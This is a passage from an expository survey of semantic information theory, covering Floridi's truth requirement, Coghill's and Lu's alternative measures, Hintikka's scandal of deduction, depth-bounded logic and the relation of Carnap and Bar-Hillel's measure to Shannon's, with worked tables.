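Floridi thought both complaints arose because the classic theory lets a sentence carry information whether or not it is true. He held that false information is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman, whereas a false leg is still a leg, though an artificial one. *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (de Medeiros, 2026) describes a related test that Floridi took from the philosopher Peter Geach. Calling something a false proposition can be split into two claims, that it is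 a proposition and that it is false. Floridi held that "false information" cannot be split in this way.

If information must be true, neither a contradiction nor "a is an old female" carries any, which answers both complaints. But the requirement also means that a statement can carry less information than something it entails. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, recalls Floridi's example of a man who phones a garage and says that his wife left the car lights on overnight and the battery is now flat. He actually left the lights on himself, so what he says is false and does not count as information. But it entails that the battery is flat, which is true and is all the mechanic needs to know.

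De Medeiros collects several objections to the requirement. James Fetzer argued in 2004 that false theories can be productive in science, as phlogiston theory was when it explained burning as the release of a substance. Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic also questioned the requirement in 2005. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2010 that organisms can be systematically misinformed, and that a biologist may need to mention the misinformation to explain the organisms' behavior. Don Fallis pointed out in 2011 that a listener can form a true belief from a false statement, or a false belief from a true one.

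Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson defended Floridi against Fetzer and Dodig-Crnkovic in 2007, arguing that they had failed to allow for more than one legitimate concept of information. This seems a fair answer to the charge that Floridi's concept is useless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Shannon had written in 1950 that a single concept would hardly serve every application. However, the same answer also defends Carnap and Bar-Hillel, because if several concepts are legitimate, one of them can apply to false sentences.

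Fresco and Michael argue in *Information and veridicality* that information cannot always be true if it is to help explain human cognition. They also hold that a contradiction's score seems paradoxical only under certain assumptions, including that "information" and "informativeness" mean the same thing. A theory of what sentences mean must also cover false ones, because we usually have to understand a sentence before we can find out whether it is true.

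### Floridi's distance from the actual state

Floridi also proposed a number for how informative a sentence is about the actual situation. His model has three individuals and two properties, so it has 64 states, like the census. He first gives each sentence a distance from the actual state, between −1 and 1:

- A complete and true description has a distance of 0.
- A true but less precise sentence has a positive distance, equal to the share of the 64 states in which it is true. For a tautology this is 1.
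- A complete description with mistakes has a negative distance, equal to minus the share of its six claims that are wrong.
- A contradiction has a distance of −1.

The informativeness of a sentence is then

1 − distance².

Suppose again that all three inhabitants are young males.

| Sentence | True or false | Distance | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c are young males | True | 0 | 1 |
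| a is a young male | True | 16/64 | 0.94 |
| a is male | True | 32/64 | 0.75 |
| At least one of the three is male or young | True | 63/64 | 0.03 |
| a is male or a is not male | True | 1 | 0 |
| a and b are young males and c is an old male | False | −1/6 | 0.97 |
| a, b and c are old males | False | −3/6 | 0.75 |
| a is male and a is not male | False | −1 | 0 |

The description with one wrong claim out of six scores 1 − (1/6)², or about 0.97, which is higher than the score for the true sentence "a is a young male". Floridi intended such results. If there are nine people in a library, the false sentence "there are ten people in the library" may be more useful than the true but vague "there is someone in the library", because it is close to the truth.

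So Floridi has to distinguish being informative from being information. The description with one mistake is very informative, but because it is false, it is not information. De Medeiros argues that this distinction is unstable and cannot serve Floridi's purpose. The table does show that a false sentence can score as well as a true one: "a, b and c are old males" is wrong about everyone's age, yet it ties with the true sentence "a is male".

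The formula also conflicts with one of Floridi's own aims, since he expected the first steps away from the truth to reduce informativeness more than later ones. In a complete description, the first mistake lowers informativeness by 1/36, and the sixth lowers it by 11/36. Floridi also defines a quantity of information, based on the area under the curve of 1 − distance², which does fall fastest at first. For a true sentence at distance d, this quantity is 1 − (3d − d³)/2, so "a is male" has an informativeness of 0.75 but a quantity of only 0.31.

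Floridi considered the reply that there is no paradox because cont and his own measure quantify different things. He rejected it because both are meant to measure how informative a sentence is. He instead reinterpreted cont as a measure of data and limited it to sentences not already known to be necessarily true or necessarily false. In practice this is close to the reply he rejected, since cont keeps its formula and its values for ordinary sentences but no longer assigns a value to contradictions.

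### Coghill's objection and the unit circle

Coghill objects that Floridi's measure does not give contradictions a score of zero, though earlier critics mostly accepted that it does. Floridi's rule for mistakes divides the number of wrong claims by the total number of claims and makes the result negative. In "a is male and a is not male", one claim of two is wrong, so the distance is −1/2 and the informativeness is 0.75. A contradiction of this form always contains at least one true claim, so its distance can never be −1, the value it would need to score zero.

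Longer contradictions score even higher. If we add "and a is female" to the complete true description, one claim in seven is wrong and the informativeness is 48/49, or 0.98, which is higher than the score of the consistent description with one mistake. According to Coghill, Simon D'Alfonso had noticed that contradictions with more true parts would score higher, and thought they should.

Coghill also points to the description in which all six claims are wrong, "a, b and c are old females". Floridi's conditions require a consistent falsehood to have a distance strictly between −1 and 0. This description is consistent, but six mistakes out of six give it a distance of exactly −1, so it scores zero, as if it were a contradiction.

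The objection about the completely wrong description is sound, since the rule breaks a condition that Floridi set. The objection about contradictions depends on how we read the rule. De Medeiros notes that Floridi stipulates the distance of −1 for contradictions and does not derive it from a formula, and Floridi introduced the rule for mistakes only for consistent falsehoods. If we follow Floridi, contradictions do score zero, but only by stipulation. Carnap and Bar-Hillel could have stipulated the same for cont without any theory of distance.

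Another problem is that the negative half of Floridi's scale measures mistakes, while the positive half measures vagueness. The description that is wrong only about c's age has a distance of −0.167. Weakening its last two claims from "c is male and c is old" to "c is male or c is old" makes it true in three states, including the actual one, and its distance jumps to 0.047 without passing through zero.

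Coghill therefore replaces the line with a quarter circle of radius 1. The actual state is at the centre, vagueness increases along one axis and falsehood along the other, and informativeness is 1 minus the square of the distance from the centre. To find this distance for a true sentence, we count the states in which it is true, subtract 1, and divide by the total number of states minus 1. For a false sentence, we do the same with the states in which it is false. The table shows the results for one person, a, who is a young male, one of four possible kinds of person.

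| True sentence | False sentence with the same score | Distance | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is a young male | a is female or old | 0 | 1 |
| a is male | a is female | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| a is male or young | a is an old female | 2/3 | 0.56 |
| a is male or a is not male | a is male and a is not male | 1 | 0 |

The same rule that scores other false sentences now gives contradictions zero. However, every sentence has the same score as its negation. The sentence "a is female or old" rules out only one kind of person, the kind that a actually is, yet it gets the highest possible score.

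Coghill defends this with a puzzle about two doors, one leading to a million dollars and the other to instant death. One guard always lies and the other always tells the truth. If you know which guard is which, you can ask either of them and choose correctly, because you do the opposite of what the liar says. But you learn which door is safe from the true sentence "the liar recommends this door", together with your knowledge that he always lies. Someone who believed him would die. Coghill's measure therefore deals with the complaint about contradictions but makes the complaint about false sentences worse.

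### Near misses

Other philosophers have based information on truthlikeness, which is how close a sentence comes to the whole truth about some subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Martin Frické (1997), Gustavo Cevolani (2011 and 2014) and D'Alfonso (2011). On their accounts a sentence can be close to the truth without being true, so a false sentence can carry information.

The encyclopedia gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "201 people will come" is false and "between 100 and 200 people will come" is true, but the false statement is more informative. A caterer who believes it will prepare one meal too many, while one who believes the true statement may prepare only half the meals needed.

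One simple way to measure closeness is to average the distances from the actual number to each number that a statement leaves open. Suppose that any number of guests from 1 to 1,000 is possible, with equal weights.

| Statement | True or false | Average distance from 200 | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people will come | False | 1 | 9.97 |
| Between 100 and 200 people will come | True | 50 | 3.31 |
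| The number of guests will not be 201 | True | 341 | 0.001 |
| 900 people will come | False | 700 | 9.97 |

The third row illustrates a point of Frické's, that a false statement can carry more information than its true negation.

The caterer's case is harder for Floridi's requirement of truth than for Carnap and Bar-Hillel. Inf also ranks "201" above "between 100 and 200", because it is more specific. But inf cannot separate "201" from "900", even though "900" would ruin the caterer. Separating them requires some idea of closeness.

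But closeness to the truth depends on how we describe things. Suppose a is a young male. "a is an old female" is wrong about both sex and age, while "a is a young female" is wrong only about sex. Now suppose we record sex and whether a person is "matched", where young males and old females are matched and everyone else is not. "a is an old female" is then wrong only about sex, while "a is a young female" is wrong about both sex and matching. The philosopher David Miller raised this kind of objection to truthlikeness in the 1970s, and it also applies to Floridi's way of counting mistakes. Under equal weights, each of these sentences has an inf of 2 bits in either vocabulary.

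The objection is weaker for numbers of guests, which have a more natural order than kinds of people. But two answers can be equally close to the truth without being equally useful. If 200 guests are coming, "199" and "201" are equally close, but a caterer who prepares 199 meals will be one short.

### Specificity with a penalty

Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, keeps the idea that improbable hypotheses say more, but also takes account of how well they fit the facts. In Lu's measure, the information that h gives about the actual case x is

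log [T(h,x) / T(h)].

T(h,x) is the truth value of h in that case, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. T(h) is the logical probability of h, which Lu calculates as the average truth value of h over all cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. We can also write the measure as

log [1/T(h)] − log [1/T(h,x)].

The first term has the same form as inf(h). The second penalizes h for not fitting the facts, and it is zero if h is completely true.

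Lu lets truth values vary smoothly where a statement leaves room for error, as the pointer on a GPS map does. We can treat the caterer's forecasts the same way, so that "about 201" is completely true if 201 people come and becomes less true along a bell curve as attendance moves away from 201. In the table, the tolerance is the standard deviation of this curve, and exactly 200 people come.

| Forecast | Truth value | Logical probability | Lu's measure, in bits |
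|---|---|---|---|
| About 201, tolerance 5 | 0.98 | 0.013 | 6.29 |
| About 210, tolerance 5 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 3.43 |
| About 220, tolerance 5 | 0.0003 | 0.013 | −5.22 |
| About 220, tolerance 20 | 0.61 | 0.050 | 3.60 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 1 | 0.101 | 3.31 |
| Between 1 and 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two forecasts of about 220 have the same centre, but the more specific one scores much worse. A smaller tolerance raises the score when the centre is right and lowers it when the centre is far off.

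The score also measures how much believing the forecast changes the probability of the actual number. Before hearing a forecast, the caterer gives 200 a probability of 0.1 percent. After "about 201", this rises to about 7.8 percent, which is 78 times as high, and the score is the base-2 logarithm of 78, about 6.29. After "about 220" with a tolerance of 5, the probability falls to 1/37 of what it was, so the score is negative, and a caterer who believes the forecast is worse off than one who has heard nothing.

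Without any tolerance, the measure penalizes a small error as heavily as a large one. If "201" means exactly 201 and 200 people come, its truth value is 0 and it scores minus infinity, as does "exactly 900". For sharp statements, Lu allows a degree of disbelief, which mixes the statement with a tautology. With a disbelief of 0.1, "a is female" has a truth value of 1 if a is female and 0.1 if a is male. If there are equal numbers of males and females, the sentence scores 0.86 bits when it is true and −2.46 bits when it is false.

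A contradiction has a truth value of 0 in every case, so its logical probability is also 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. It therefore has no score unless we stipulate one, which seems better than giving it the highest score. But the measure has the drawbacks that its logical probabilities, unlike Carnap and Bar-Hillel's, depend on how often things happen, and that somebody has to choose the tolerance.

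### Before and after the facts

Floridi, Coghill, Lu and the defenders of truthlikeness all use measures that require knowing the actual state. These measures are suitable for judging a forecast after the event, but not for assessing a message whose truth is still in doubt. A week before the event, the caterer can work out that "201 people will come" carries more information than "between 100 and 200 people will come", but cannot yet know which is closer to the truth.

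Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted to measure a sentence's content, and "a is an old female" has as much content as "a is a young male" whichever of them is true. Critics who complain that false sentences score as well as true ones are therefore asking for a different concept, a measure of how well a sentence fits the world. Lu's formula measures that fit by subtracting a penalty from a score like inf, so it keeps the original idea.

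The complaint about contradictions is a stronger objection to the original theory, because it concerns what a sentence would convey even to an ideal receiver. For single sentences, we can easily fix the problem by leaving contradictions without a score. This doesn't change any comparison between consistent sentences.

Corrections are harder to handle, because inf measures how much information a receiver has, not what the receiver learns by finding out that they were wrong. Suppose the receiver who accepted "a is male" hears "a is female", believes it, and drops the earlier claim. The receiver had 1 bit before and has 1 bit now, a net gain of zero, although they now believe the opposite about a. If the receiver keeps both claims instead, inf is infinite, which doesn't measure what they learned either.

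## Why do theorems of logic and mathematics carry no information?

A tautology, the opposite of a contradiction, is true in every state, so its logical probability is 1, and both its cont and its inf are zero.

A conclusion also has zero information relative to premises that entail it. If a consistent sentence e entails h, then "h and e" is true in exactly the states in which e is true. So m(h and e) = m(e), and both cont(h/e) and inf(h/e) are zero.

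The two results are connected, because e entails h exactly when "if e then h" is a tautology. If a proof has several premises, we can join them with "and" to form e. The conclusion adds no information to the premises, however long the proof is.

### Multiplication and medians

Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave two examples at the start of their report. The first is "17 × 19 = 323", which carries no information at all. The second is the theorem that the three medians of a triangle, the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side, meet in one point. It carries no information relative to a complete set of axioms for Euclidean geometry. The census language cannot express either sentence, but they said the result would hold under every definition they were considering.

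Bar-Hillel and Carnap did not deny that people learn theorems of logic and mathematics. They wrote that the amount of psychological information in these theorems "might even be rather high" for some people.

The ideal receiver already knows that 17 × 19 is 323 and, after accepting the axioms of geometry, immediately knows that a triangle's medians meet at a single point. A child who works out the product on paper learns something, but the 1952 report gives no way to measure how much.

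### The scandal of deduction

Hintikka thought logicians needed a better answer. The philosopher C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and in 1973 Hintikka wrote that there was an equally disquieting "scandal of deduction". *Hintikka on Information and Deduction* (Sagüillo 2014) quotes a passage in which Hintikka imagines a clever freshman who has just heard that logical truths have no empirical content. The freshman asks in what sense deduction then gives us new information, "for what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?" Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel had posed a similar puzzle in 1934. An inference is valid only if the premises contain the conclusion, and useful only if the conclusion is new, so it seems no inference can be both valid and useful.

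D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, discuss Hempel's 1945 answer to the problem, which resembles Carnap and Bar-Hillel's. Hempel held that Pythagoras's theorem repeats part of the axioms of geometry, just as "this figure is a triangle" repeats part of "this figure is a right triangle". To him, the theorem is new only psychologically, because we had not noticed that the axioms contained it. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected to this kind of justification of deduction. If recognising the premises as true already meant recognising the conclusion as true, he argued, anyone who accepted some axioms would know all the theorems that follow from them, and mathematicians would only have to write them down.

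Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see just by looking that a conclusion follows from its premises. In the census, we could list all 64 states and check that the premises rule out every state that the conclusion rules out. But this does not work for first-order logic, which has relations and the quantifiers "every" and "some". No mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a tautology. Hintikka thought it "well-nigh absurd" to have a measure of information that nobody can calculate, since one purpose of such a measure is to let us review what we know.

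### Possibilities that are only apparent

Hintikka's remedy was to count possibilities as they appear before we have done all the logic. He used the same constituents that gave laws a positive probability, each of which specifies which kinds of individual exist. In a language with relations, a description of an individual must also include how it is related to others, and how those are related to still others. The depth of a constituent is the number of quantifiers nested inside one another. "Someone is young" has depth 1, and "someone admires everyone" has depth 2.

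Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, works through a language whose only relation is "less than", at depth 2:

1. An individual either is or is not less than itself, which gives 2 options.
2. A second individual raises three more questions: whether the first is less than it, whether it is less than the first, and whether it is less than itself. The answers can be combined in 2³ = 8 ways.
3. To describe the first individual, we state for each of these 8 combinations whether some second individual fits it. That gives 2⁸ = 256 options, or 512 with the 2 from the first step.
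4. A constituent states which of these 512 kinds exist, so there are 2⁵¹² constituents, a number with 155 digits.

The information in a sentence consists of the constituents it rules out among those of the same depth as the sentence. We can expand a constituent into a list of deeper ones, which describe how a further individual could be related to those already mentioned.

Many constituents are inconsistent. A mechanical test can identify some of them, which are called trivially inconsistent. Others pass the test, and their inconsistency appears only when we expand them. Hintikka proved that for every inconsistent constituent there is some depth at which all its expansions fail the test. But no general method can calculate this depth in advance. If one could, we could recognise every tautology mechanically by expanding each constituent that far and running the test.

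Surface information counts as possible every constituent that the test has not yet eliminated, whereas depth information counts only the consistent ones. As we expand the constituents and eliminate more of them, surface information changes but depth information stays the same. Depth information equals Carnap and Bar-Hillel's semantic information.

For example, let A be "someone admires everyone" and B be "someone is admired by nobody". Each is possible by itself, but they cannot both be true. To see this, we have to consider the two people together. The first admires everyone, including the second, but nobody admires the second. A therefore entails "not B", that is, "everyone is admired by somebody". Real constituents are far more detailed, and a good test might catch such a simple conflict immediately. But suppose we have not yet noticed it and start by giving equal weight to the four combinations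 of truth values for A and B.

| Combination | Weight before the proof | Weight after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 0 |
| A and not B | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B and not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The proof eliminates the first combination, and the other three share its weight. The scores change as follows:

| Sentence | Surface information before, in bits | Surface information after, in bits |
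|---|---|---|
| A: someone admires everyone | 1 | 1.58 |
| Not B: everyone is admired by somebody | 1 | 0.58 |
| What "not B" adds to A | 1 | 0 |
| A and B are not both true | 0.42 | 0 |

The surface information in A rises by 0.58 bits, because we now know that A rules out more than it seemed to. Its depth information was 1.58 bits all along. The logical truth in the last row carries some surface information until we prove it. In this sense the freshman is right that people learn from proofs.

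However, the surface information in "not B" falls, because one of the two combinations it seemed to rule out turned out not to be a possibility. Since the weights always add up to 1, whenever a proof raises the score of one sentence, it lowers the score of that sentence's negation. Hintikka (2005), in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, doubted that merely apparent possibilities could be weighted in an interesting way. He suggested instead measuring surface information by how difficult it is to eliminate them.

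Surface information also breaks the rule that sentences which entail each other have the same content. Huang, who uses constituents to represent the beliefs of a machine that learns to prove theorems, considers this an advantage. If the machine had to give equivalent sentences the same probability, it would need a prover to determine which sentences are equivalent. It should instead keep some belief in every possibility that it has not yet refuted. Huang presents the idea as theoretical, because the memory it requires grows faster than exponentially with depth.

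### Inferences that gain nothing

Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected in 2008 that Hintikka's measure applies to only some of the deductions that people find informative. It covers a restricted set of inferences that involve relations, but assigns no information gain to inferences in propositional logic, which uses only words like "not", "and" and "or", or to inferences in languages that have properties but no relations.

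The census is such a language. All its state-descriptions are consistent, so there are no merely apparent possibilities to eliminate, and surface and depth information are the same. A detective who combines forty clues of the form "if the butler was out, the window was open" may take a day to find the culprit, but gains no information by this measure. Hintikka accepted that propositional logic is uninformative, because a mechanical procedure can settle any question in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his attempt to solve the problem "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful".

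Sagüillo objects to distinguishing two kinds of information. The premises contain the conclusion whether or not anyone has noticed, and by deducing it we come to know that they do. Our knowledge grows, but the information stays the same. This removes the apparent paradox. Like Hintikka, Sagüillo thinks the novelty is more than psychological. But this account does not specify how much a person learns from a particular proof, or explain why we learn more from some proofs than from others.

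### Reasoning from temporary assumptions

D'Agostino and Floridi start from the inferences that Hintikka left out. Propositional logic has a mechanical procedure, but it may take too long to be useful. A table of all cases doubles in length with each new atomic sentence, so 40 atomic sentences need about a trillion rows. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a fast method for recognising every tautology would also give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. D'Agostino and Floridi relied on the widely accepted conjecture that there is no fast method for recognising every tautology. If the conjecture is true, we often cannot find out in practice whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and it seems odd to call such a conclusion uninformative.

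D'Agostino and Floridi propose to grade inferences by their use of "virtual information", by which they mean temporary assumptions that go beyond the premises. An inference has depth 0 if it needs none. For example, if Anna or Ben has the key and Anna does not have it, we can conclude that Ben has it just from the meanings of "or" and "not". D'Agostino and Floridi compare such inferences to the easy steps in a sudoku, where the numbers already in place leave only one option for a cell.

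Now suppose that Anna or Ben has the key, that the office is open if Anna has it, and that the office is open if Ben has it. The office must be open, but no direct step leads there:

1. Assume that Anna has the key. Then the office is open.
2. Assume instead that she does not. Then Ben has it, and the office is open.
3. It is open in both cases, so we can drop the assumptions and keep the conclusion.

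This inference has depth 1. In general, we can reach a conclusion at depth k if, for some atomic sentence, assuming the sentence and assuming its negation each let us reach that conclusion at depth k − 1. We can repeat this step any number of times, because the depth limits only how many assumptions are in force at the same time.

| Premises | Conclusion | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Anna or Ben has the key. Anna does not have it. | Ben has it. | 0 |
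| Anna or Ben has the key. If Anna has it, the office is open. If Ben has it, the office is open. | The office is open. | 1 |
| None | Anna has the key or she does not. | 1 |
| The office is open if Anna and Ben are both in, if only Anna is in, if only Ben is in, and if neither is in. | The office is open. | 2 |

In the last row we first make an assumption about Anna and then, while keeping it, another about Ben.

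At each fixed depth there is a fast method for checking whether a conclusion follows. For a problem of length n, the time at depth k grows at most in proportion to n to the power 2k + 2. Doubling the length multiplies this bound by 4 at depth 0, by 16 at depth 1 and by 64 at depth 2. With no limit on depth, we get all of propositional logic, for which the bound is exponential.

D'Agostino and Floridi call the information available at depth 0 shallow information. Reasoning at depth 0 does not increase it, but reasoning at greater depths can. At the other extreme, no deduction increases Carnap and Bar-Hillel's semantic information. According to *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi differ from Hintikka in asking how efficient a mechanical procedure is, rather than whether one exists.

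Their grading covers the detective's clues, but depth does not always match how hard something is for a person to work out. One of their examples takes eleven steps to reach a conclusion from seven premises, but every step is at depth 0, so the inference counts as uninformative. "Anna has the key or she does not" has depth 1, although nobody needs to work it out.

"17 × 19 = 323" is also a problem for the grading. We can write the multiplication in binary, with each digit of the result defined by "and", "or" and "not" from the digits of 17 and 19. Every digit then follows directly from earlier ones, so the calculation has depth 0, although a person doing it on paper may well not know the answer beforehand. Factoring 323 does require temporary assumptions, because the digits of the product do not determine those of the factors one by one. The grading therefore distinguishes following a routine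 from searching for an answer, but it does not measure what people learn from a long routine.

### Less than ideal receivers

Depth-bounded logic is one way to correct for receivers who fall short of the ideal. For example, a receiver limited to depth 3 knows everything that follows at that depth and perhaps nothing deeper. According to *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013), real agents can approximate the ideal agent as closely as we like as their computational resources grow.

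*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) extends the idea to degrees of belief. For each depth, it defines belief functions that approximate probabilities and coincide with them in the limit. At a limited depth, the belief in "h or k" may differ from the sum of the beliefs in h and in k, even if h and k exclude each other. A lack of information about h also does not automatically count as information that h is false. These functions might replace m(h) in calculating how many bits a limited receiver gets from a conclusion, though the result would depend on the chosen depth.

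D'Agostino and Larese (2023), in *A depth-bounded approach to classical first-order logic*, identify conceptual and technical difficulties in Hintikka's work on logic with relations and quantifiers. They apply the depth-bounded approach to this logic as well.

A more recent theory bases information on inference. Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym (2026), in *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, replace the requirement that information be true with the requirement that it be inferable. Their basic unit, the "inferon", has its own simple inference rules. A message informs a receiver only if the receiver can derive what the message is about from these rules and the rules the receiver already has. The same message can therefore inform an expert but not a beginner.

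This allows for differences between receivers, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel left to pragmatics. But if "can derive" covers derivations of any length, a student who has the rules of geometry can already derive the theorem about medians, and the freshman's question remains unanswered. To answer it, the theory would also have to limit how much reasoning a receiver can do, as the depth-bounded approach does. Collinson and colleagues describe their work as a first step and leave numerical measures of information for later.

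## How does the measure relate to Shannon's?

Claude Shannon's formula for the information in a message x looks just like the formula for the information in a sentence h:

information in x = log (1/p(x)),

inf(h) = log (1/m(h)).

Both measures give a result in bits, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out the analogy when they define inf, but the two measures use different kinds of probability. Shannon's p(x) is the probability that a source will send x, which an engineer can estimate by counting how often the source has sent it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's m(h) is the logical probability that h is true. It doesn't depend on how often anyone sends h, as Shao, Cao and Gündüz (2022) note in *A Theory of Semantic Communication*.

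If a desert weather station reports "no rain" on 99 days out of 100, each of these reports carries 0.014 bits by Shannon's measure. By Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, if "rainy" is a basic property of the language, "day 1 is not rainy" carries 1 bit before any evidence, whatever the climate.

### The cost of sending a sentence

Lastras, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory*, use the sentence "not X₁, or X₂" to show why inf does not measure the number of bits needed to transmit a sentence. A census version would be "a is not male, or b is young". Of the four combinations of a's sex and b's age, only the one where a is male and b is old makes the sentence false. With equal weights its logical probability is 3/4, so its inf is log (4/3), or 0.415 bits.

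The number of bits it takes to send the sentence depends on what the receiver needs. Lastras and colleagues require that the receiver be able to infer exactly what the sender can infer from the sentence. The receiver must therefore be able to reconstruct the sentence's range, the set of three combinations in which it is true. Four combinations form 2⁴ = 16 sets, and the message has to identify one of them. The best code length is log (1/P), where P is the probability that the sender chooses a sentence with this range.

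| How often the sender chooses this range | Bits needed to send it | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 | 0.415 |
| One time in 16 | 4 | 0.415 |
| One time in 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.415 |

No code could give every sentence a length equal to its inf, even if fractions of a bit were allowed. For a receiver to be able to read messages sent without gaps, the sum of 2 to the power of minus the length over all possible messages cannot exceed 1. If the length is inf, each term is the sentence's logical probability. Each of the four combinations belongs to 8 of the 16 ranges and adds 1/4 to the probability of each, so the sum is 4 × 8 × 1/4 = 8. Logical probabilities can add up to much more than 1 because many sentences can be true together, whereas a source sends one message at a time, so the probabilities of its messages add up to 1.

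The difference is larger for the whole census. Its 64 states form 2⁶⁴ ranges, so a sender who picks one at random needs 64 bits to convey it. But that range usually contains about half the states, so a sentence with that range has an inf of only about 1 bit.

The two measures agree if, for example, the sender always sends the true state-description and each of the 64 is true equally often. The message then needs 6 bits, and its inf is also 6 bits. The measures agree only if exactly one of the possible messages is true, the sender sends that one, and each is true with a frequency equal to its logical probability.

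Li (2025), in *Coding-Logic Correspondence*, draws a related distinction between knowing that it will rain tomorrow and knowing whether it will rain. Knowing that it will rain is having the information in an event E, which amounts to −log P(E). Knowing whether it will rain is knowing the value of a random variable, a quantity that can turn out in different ways. Engineers usually need the second kind of information, because they must design a code before they know which message the source will produce. Inf measures the first kind, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel also had a way to get from one kind to the other.

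### The expected information in an answer

Carnap and Bar-Hillel consider a thermometer that shows only "warm", "temperate" or "cold", in a place where most past readings were "cold". If the evidence gives "cold" a probability of 0.90, "temperate" 0.08 and "warm" 0.02, these readings carry 0.15, 3.64 and 5.64 bits respectively. Their plain average is 3.15 bits. As an estimate of the information to expect from the next reading, they call this kind of average "utterly inadequate", since it counts the rare readings as heavily as the common one. They instead weight each amount by the probability of the reading, which gives 0.54 bits.

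The same calculation works for any list of hypotheses if the evidence e guarantees that exactly one of them is true:

expected inf = the sum of c(h,e) × log (1/c(h,e)) over all h on the list.

This quantity has the form of Shannon's entropy, with degrees of confirmation in place of statistical probabilities, so the familiar theorems about entropy hold for it too. It is zero when the evidence makes one hypothesis certain. Its maximum for n hypotheses is log n, reached when all are equally probable.

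In the census, suppose we know that a and b are male and want to know whether c is. Under m*, the probability is 2/3 for "male" and 1/3 for "female", so the expected information is 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585 = 0.918 bits. Under equal weights it is 1 bit.

With m* and enough evidence, the expected inf can also approach Shannon's entropy. For example, if a language has a single basic property and a source produces individuals at random, each with a 90% chance of having that property, the source's entropy is 0.469 bits. The table shows how much someone would expect to learn from the next individual if 90% of those seen so far had the property.

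| Individuals observed | Number with the property | Expected inf under m*, in bits | Expected inf under equal weights, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.650 | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.493 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.472 | 1 |

The expected inf under m* approaches the entropy because the degree of confirmation approaches the observed frequency, which an engineer would use as well.

This works only because each individual is independent of the one before. Shannon's theory can account for patterns such as q almost always being followed by u in English text, but the languages of the 1952 report cannot, because their individuals have no order. Carnap was already working on an inductive logic for individuals in a sequence, and he and Bar-Hillel predicted that it would make a theory of semantic information for "sequential universes" fairly straightforward.

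### The intelligence test

In the longest worked example in this part of the report, a man called Jones takes a test to determine whether he is bright, average or dull. On the available evidence, the probabilities of his intelligence and his score are as follows.

| | More than 80 percent | 60 to 80 percent | Less than 60 percent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
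| Dull | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

We can now work out how much the test should tell us:

1. Before the test, finding out Jones's intelligence directly would give us 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits on average.
2. A high score rules out "dull" and leaves "bright" and "average" equally probable. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so we have gained 0.5. A low score does the same with "dull" and "average".
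3. After a middle score, the probabilities are still 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The uncertainty stays at 1.5 bits, and we have gained nothing.
4. The average uncertainty after the test is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25 bits, and the average gain is 0.25.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel conclude that the test is "a pretty poor one". They suggest comparing tests by their average gain, which they call the amount of specification. A test that only separated average people from everybody else, without error, would gain 1 bit and leave 0.5.

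Shannon's theory has the same quantities. If we think of Jones's intelligence as the signal sent and his score as the signal received over a noisy line, the remaining 1.25 bits are what Shannon called the equivocation, which measures how uncertain the receiver still is about the signal sent. The 0.25 bits gained are the mutual information between the two signals. We can calculate it by adding the entropies of intelligence and score and subtracting the entropy of the two together: 1.5 + 1.5 − 2.75 = 0.25. The calculation is symmetrical, so we would learn as much about Jones's score from his intelligence as we learn about his intelligence from his score.

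Carnap and Bar-Hillel also applied the idea of noise to thermometers and weather forecasts, treating a reading as a distorted version of the temperature and a forecast as a distorted version of the weather. But they doubted whether one should go on to describe nature as sending us messages. That analogy might help in finding ideas, but it could strain the word "communication" too much. The physicist Jerome Rothstein had already described nature this way in 1951. As Anta (2023) explains in *Information, meaning and physics*, Rothstein treated the object of a measurement as the source, the instrument as the transmitter and the observer as the destination.

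### When a result makes us less certain

On average, a test cannot increase our uncertainty, but a particular result can. Suppose a and b are young males, and we want to know c's sex. Under m* the uncertainty is 0.918 bits. If we learn that c is young, it falls to 0.811 bits, because c now looks more like the other two. If we learn that c is old, it rises to 1 bit. The first result has a probability of 2/3, so the test reduces the uncertainty by 0.044 bits on average.

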